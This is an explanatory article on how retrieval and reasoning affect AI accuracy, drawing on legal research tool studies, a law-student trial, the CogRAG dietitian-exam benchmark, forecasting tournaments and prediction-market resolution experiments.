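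Legal sources also differ from encyclopedia articles in that a genuine, accurate document may no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI stated a rule about searching cars from a California case known as *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned that rule. A similarity search may rank an overruled case as highly as the one that replaced it, since both discuss the same subject in the same terms. Deciding which one governs requires knowing how courts relate to one another. Westlaw's tool wrote that a Nebraska Supreme Court decision had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which no state court can do.

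Westlaw's tool often repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. This apparent safeguard left the false claim in the answer and made it harder to detect, because it removed the link that would have shown readers the case was overruled.

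*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, and that tests should check whether the authority justifies the claim. This standard is stricter than checking whether a source contains certain words. For example, *Arturo D.* contains the rule that Lexis+ AI stated, but a lawyer can no longer rely on it.

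### A trial of retrieval and reasoning

Magesh and colleagues studied the tools' answers to legal questions, most of which had a right or wrong answer. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, examined the work people produced with such tools. Their randomized trial, run in October and November 2024, compared Vincent AI, a RAG product from the legal publisher vLex, with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

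The trial gave 127 law students six tasks, including writing a legal memo, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Each student completed two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, each on a scale from 1 to 7, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

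LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from the preprint:

| Outcome | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality on four tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Tasks with significantly better analysis | None reported | 3 of 6 |
| Effect on accuracy | Mixed | Mixed, but better on one task |
| Hallucinations in all students' work | 3 | 11 |

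The retrieval tool produced fewer hallucinations and the reasoning model produced deeper analysis, which seems to fit the common view. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. But their work improved, mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, so retrieval alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, however. Vincent ran on a different model from o1-preview and also wrote parts of the prompt for its users. A cleaner test would give two groups the same model, with search enabled for only one group. The hallucination counts are also small. If the tools had been equally prone to hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time. Students could also catch a tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the counts measure the combined performance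 of student and tool.

The only improvement in accuracy complicates the contrast. It came with o1-preview, on a task that required students to analyze a complaint supplied with the assignment, so no search was necessary. If students gave the complaint to the model, as seems likely, they grounded the model themselves. On this reading, the reasoning model was most accurate when it had the right text, and the trial supports combining the two methods rather than choosing between them. Schwarcz and colleagues also expect larger gains from a combination, but they didn't test one.

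### Legal tools since 2024

Legal products have changed since these tests, and many now combine retrieval with reasoning models. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 questions. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that their scores were within four points of one another. This suggests that specialized legal products no longer offered a large advantage for ordinary research questions. It doesn't show that grounding had stopped mattering, because ChatGPT can search the web.

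*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the products still struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions. These questions require a model to decide which court's rule applies, the same step that often went wrong in 2024. In HALLUHARD, too, search lowered the rate of failed legal claims for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.2-thinking.

Errors continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. More people are using the tools and more are looking for mistakes, so these counts don't show that the tools have become less reliable. Grounded products contribute to the errors. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

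Checking citations with another model helps only partly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines this recall (R) with precision (P), the share of its warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

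If both figures describe the same set of warnings, precision was about 41%, so roughly six in ten warnings were false alarms. The model averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and every model tested had trouble with the subtler errors. A lawyer would still have to read the cases behind the warnings.

### A dietitian exam at five levels

The legal studies don't show how the benefit of retrieval changes as questions demand more judgment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CogRAG*, using questions from China's dietitian qualification exam. They labeled each question with a level of Bloom's taxonomy, from remembering to evaluating, and three registered dietitians reviewed the labels.

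The table gives the percentage of scenario-based questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly. Plain RAG here means an embedding search over about 62,000 nutrition questions and their answers. CogRAG adds a second search and a structured method of reasoning. The number of questions at each level can be inferred from the percentages.

| Level | Questions | No retrieval | Plain RAG | CogRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
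| Remember | 30 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Understand | 56 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Apply | 77 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 83.1 |
| Analyze | 191 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| Evaluate | 25 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 |
| All | 379 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 80.5 |

For the last column, CogRAG received the correct level of each question. It also scored 80.5% overall when it predicted the level itself, but some of the published scores by level don't correspond to a whole number of questions.

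Plain RAG removed half of the model's errors at the lowest level, about a third at Apply and a fifth at Analyze. At Evaluate, it corrected a net of one question out of 25. These results roughly fit the idea that documents help less as a question demands more judgment.

The pattern isn't stable, though. The same search raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at Evaluate from 20% to 40%, its largest gain at any level, while keyword search lowered Qwen's from 56% to 48%. With only 25 questions, each answer changes the score by four points. These results show at most that retrieval can help at every level, including the highest.

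### What CogRAG adds to retrieval

CogRAG classifies a question as lower-order (remember or understand) or higher-order (apply, analyze or evaluate). A model then rates how relevant the retrieved passages are and how strongly they support each answer option. If relevance is low, or if the two leading options are too close, the system searches again. It looks for missing facts and definitions if the question is lower-order, or for a rule that would separate the two leading options if it is higher-order.

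In the protein example, the second search might find guidance on patients who have both kidney disease and malnutrition. That guidance could settle a question that seemed to require judgment, much as a retrieved lemma can replace part of a proof.

The model then fills in a template instead of reasoning freely. For a higher-order question, it lists the conditions in the case and two to five applicable rules, applies the rules, compares the options and gives an answer. A final check tests whether the answer follows from the comparison.

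On the exam's 811 shorter questions, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each part for Qwen3-8B:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 73.4% |
| Search restricted to the question's topic | 79.5% |
| The same, with a second search | 82.9% |
| The same initial search, with the reasoning template | 83.7% |
| Second search and reasoning template | 85.8% |

The template raised accuracy by 4.2 points with no additional search, so that gain came from how the model used the passages. Grounding therefore can't account for all of CogRAG's rise from 63.3% to 80.5% on the scenario questions. Classifying the questions contributed very little there, since the system got only one fewer of the 379 right when the researchers treated every question as higher-order.

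Free chain-of-thought reasoning scored 80.1% with the same passages, and 7.6% of its responses didn't give a valid answer. The researchers attribute this to its lack of structure. However, their experiments usually limited output to 256 tokens, which could cut off a long explanation before it reached an answer, so free reasoning might have done better with a higher limit.

Wang and colleagues also traced each wrong answer to the step where it first went wrong. Without retrieval, Qwen made 59 errors on Analyze-level questions, and about 34 of them (58%) began with a missing fact. With CogRAG, it made 40 errors, and about 9 of them (22%) began that way. The number that began at a later step rose from about 25 to about 31.

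So the improvement on these analytical questions came entirely from correcting errors that had started as gaps in knowledge. Some of the model's other errors may have appeared only because it now got past the first step. The gain would look like better analysis if it were judged only by the type of question.

An exam can't show how a model would handle a patient with conflicting needs. Even at the Evaluate level, each question has an official answer, and the exam's writers choose which facts about the patient to include. In a consultation, the dietitian may need to ask about those facts, and the patient may reasonably prefer a different balance of risks.

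### News and forecasting

No document contains the answer to a forecasting question at the time of the forecast, but search can still provide recent news, past frequencies and other people's estimates. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast quality, helps separate the value of this information from the quality of the judgment. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

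Suppose that q is the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, and p is the forecast. The expected score is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that the information leaves, and the second is the penalty for misjudging that information. Without recent news, an election might look even, so q is 0.5 and the best possible expected score is 0.25. If search finds news that raises q to 0.9, a forecaster who gives 0.7 has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.13. Search has reduced the first term from 0.25 to 0.09, but the forecaster has added 0.04 by giving the news too little weight.

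In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran an experiment in which eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that their scores were close and that chance could explain the differences.

The experiment doesn't show that search is useless. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so its weights contain nothing about the events of 2026. It is more likely that the various setups found much the same news. The tournament's 297 scored questions could also have been too few to reveal real differences. If one bot gives 60% to events whose correct probability is 70%, and another gives 70%, the first bot's Brier score will be worse by 0.01 on average. But over 297 such questions, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 0.005 in either direction. Metaculus uses other scoring rules,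 but the same problem applies to them.

Metaculus also reports that professional forecasters beat the bots in that tournament. The professionals may have found better information or judged the same information better, so their lead doesn't show how much the bots would gain from better search.

ForecastBench, another benchmark, shows how a document can supply the judgment itself. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%, and the benchmark gives forecasters this price. In July 2026 its operator announced that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

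*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) replied that the forecasters had trouble improving on the market price they were given. By August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so, so the criticism applies to people as well as to models.

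A model that copies the market price will score well without weighing any evidence, because the traders have already weighed it. Grounding then improves the answer by replacing the model's own reasoning, as retrieved solutions do in mathematics. Copying the price is useful to someone who wants a good forecast, but it fails when no market exists, and the resulting score is little evidence of how the model would judge raw news.

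### Incomplete evidence about past events

After a prediction market closes, someone has to determine whether the event happened. This should be easier than forecasting, but the available reports may be incomplete. Kota gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, up to ten sources for each of 1,189 closed questions from the US market Kalshi. Each model had to answer yes or no, and each was right 81–82% of the time.

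Some errors came directly from the search. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search results named confirmed hosts but didn't mention Powell, and all three models wrongly answered no.

In other cases, the models drew too strong a conclusion from missing information. One question asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would exceed 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. The sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models answered no because a forecast doesn't prove that the index reached that level. But the sources couldn't have reported a rise that happened after they were published, so the lack of a report was no evidence against it. Kota calls this a temporal reasoning error, but it began as a retrieval error, since a page with the actual index values would have settled the question.

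The most interesting failure was on a question about whether the first budget bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. In the sources, the estimated cuts were about $625 billion in one version and more than $200 billion higher in another. All three models inferred that the total would probably exceed the threshold but answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

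Kota treats this as a misreading of the available evidence. Strictly, the evidence was insufficient, and abstaining would have been reasonable if the models had been able to. With only two options, they had to choose the more likely one, but their answers applied a standard of proof instead. Better documents would have corrected the answer without changing the standard the models applied.

A clearer misreading occurred on a question about a Taylor Swift album. The supplied rules showed that the question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics, but one model took "Star" to be the name of a performer. This is an inference error, because the model had the rules in its context.

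Kota doesn't count how often each kind of error occurred, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 91% expected if their errors had been independent. Shared evidence could explain this, since a missing page affects every model that needs it, and so could a shared tendency to require explicit proof.

Discussion didn't help the models use the evidence better. In a second version of the experiment, each model read the others' arguments and could revise its answer. Accuracy was about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong arguments. However, the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so debate reduced the number of correct answers by two. The rest of the gap must have existed before the models read one another's arguments.

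Disagreement was more useful as a warning. When the three models answered independently and split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. They agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and were right on 97.9% of those. A market operator could settle those questions automatically and have people examine the rest.
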